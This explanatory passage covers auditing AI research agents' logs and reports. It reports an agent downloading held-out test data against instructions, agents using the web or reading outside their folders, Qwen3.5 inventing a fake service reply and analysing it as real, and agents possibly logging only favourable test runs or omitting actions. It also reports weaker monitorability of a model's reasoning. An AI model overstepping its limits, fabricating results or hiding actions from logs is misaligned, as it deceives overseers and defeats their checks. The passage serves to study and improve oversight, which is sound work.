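The audit agent also found a real violation. An earlier run of DiscoveryAgent had downloaded held-out test data from the internet, against its instructions. The log showed the round in which this happened, so the developers restored the version from before that round, which few human research groups could do with their own projects. They then blocked the download and reran the rest.

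### Consistent false results

In these audits, the logs were genuine and only the reports were false. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) tested a harder case, using 74 scientific calculations known to be correct and a faulty version of each. In 49 of the faulty versions, the report, the results file and the run log disagreed. In the other 25, Dong wrote the same wrong number in all three. Dong preregistered the design.

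A program that traced every reported number to its source caught all 49 inconsistent versions and none of the 25 consistent fabrications. An AI auditor flagged 23 of the 25, usually by working out the answer from the code, though two of those flags were based on wrong calculations. It also flagged 12 of the 74 correct versions. Eight of those had real defects that Dong had accidentally introduced while preparing the files, and the other four were false alarms.

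Rerunning the code also worked well here. It missed four faulty versions, all with outputs close to zero, where the change was within the tolerance. Unlike LaCour's invented data, these fabricated results differed from the output of a working program.

The AI auditor did much worse on general programming tasks. After eight independent readings, it had flagged 30% of the defective programs and 16% of the correct ones. The defects were hard to find because every program had passed the visible tests. Two AI raters judged that most of the defects that several auditors missed concerned behaviour the task description did not specify.

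In a third test, the auditor examined small tables of scientific data with planted faults. It failed to flag any of the 20 files with duplicated rows. Carlisle's simple spreadsheet checks caught such duplicates, so an editor has little reason to use a language model to find them.

All the planted faults were Dong's own, and the files were small. The auditor might miss more in a log with thousands of steps.

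### Actions and runs missing from the log

An auditor can examine only what is in the log. *RIDAR* instructed its auditor to treat the log as complete, so the auditor can call an experiment invented if it appears in the report but not in the log. If the log is in fact incomplete, the auditor may call a real experiment invented because the agent ran it elsewhere, and it will miss any violation that left no entry.

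Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, explains why a more careful reading can't solve this. Suppose a paper claims that the agent scored its method on the test set only once. The agent may have done so, or it may have scored 20 versions and logged only the best. The log would be identical in both cases, so an auditor who has only the log must reach the same verdict in both and can't honestly confirm the claim in either.

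But a log that contains 20 test scores disproves the claim. Finding a violation in a genuine log is therefore much stronger evidence than finding none.

Digital signatures don't remove the difficulty. In a hash chain, each entry includes a hash of the previous one, so anyone who edits an old entry breaks the chain. But the chain stays intact if the agent never logged an action. Zhao, Dai, Yang and colleagues tested this in their preprint *Hearsay* (2026) by planting 28 omissions and fabrications. A hash chain on the log the harness kept about itself exposed none of them, while a log kept outside the harness exposed all 28.

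Many agent logs are not even signed, so readers have to trust whoever holds them. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) found no mention of signing or protection against tampering in the descriptions of the logging systems it reviewed.

Zhao recommends comparing the agent's log with one that someone else keeps. For research agents, that could be the model provider's record of sessions, the computing centre's record of jobs, or the test-data server's record of requests. The comparison would work only if every relevant action had to pass through the service keeping the second log. A researcher with a second account, or a copy of the test data on a laptop, could still bypass it.

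An agent's log mixes program output, which records what ran, with the agent's own comments and summaries. In one of Yang and colleagues' tasks, Qwen3.5 had to call an outside service but had no access key. It invented a reply, including a realistic message number and usage statistics, and analysed it as if it were genuine. An auditor who looked only for a saved reply would have found one, and would need the code that created it or the service's own records to discover that it was fake.

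The auditing system in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) records every tool call and file access through channels the agents cannot change, and compares the state of the system before and after each run, so it does not rely on the agents' descriptions. The agents' reasoning may become less useful as evidence. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models.

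A set of logs can also be missing whole runs, even when every log in it is complete. In *Agentic Distributional Regression* (2026), a study of statistical programs written by agents, the researchers searched every log for signs that an agent had used the web or looked outside its own folder. They discarded and repeated any run in which an agent had done so, however minor the breach.

This was a reasonable way to ensure that the surviving programs were the agents' own work. The researchers disclosed it and warned against using their results to estimate how often a first attempt succeeds.
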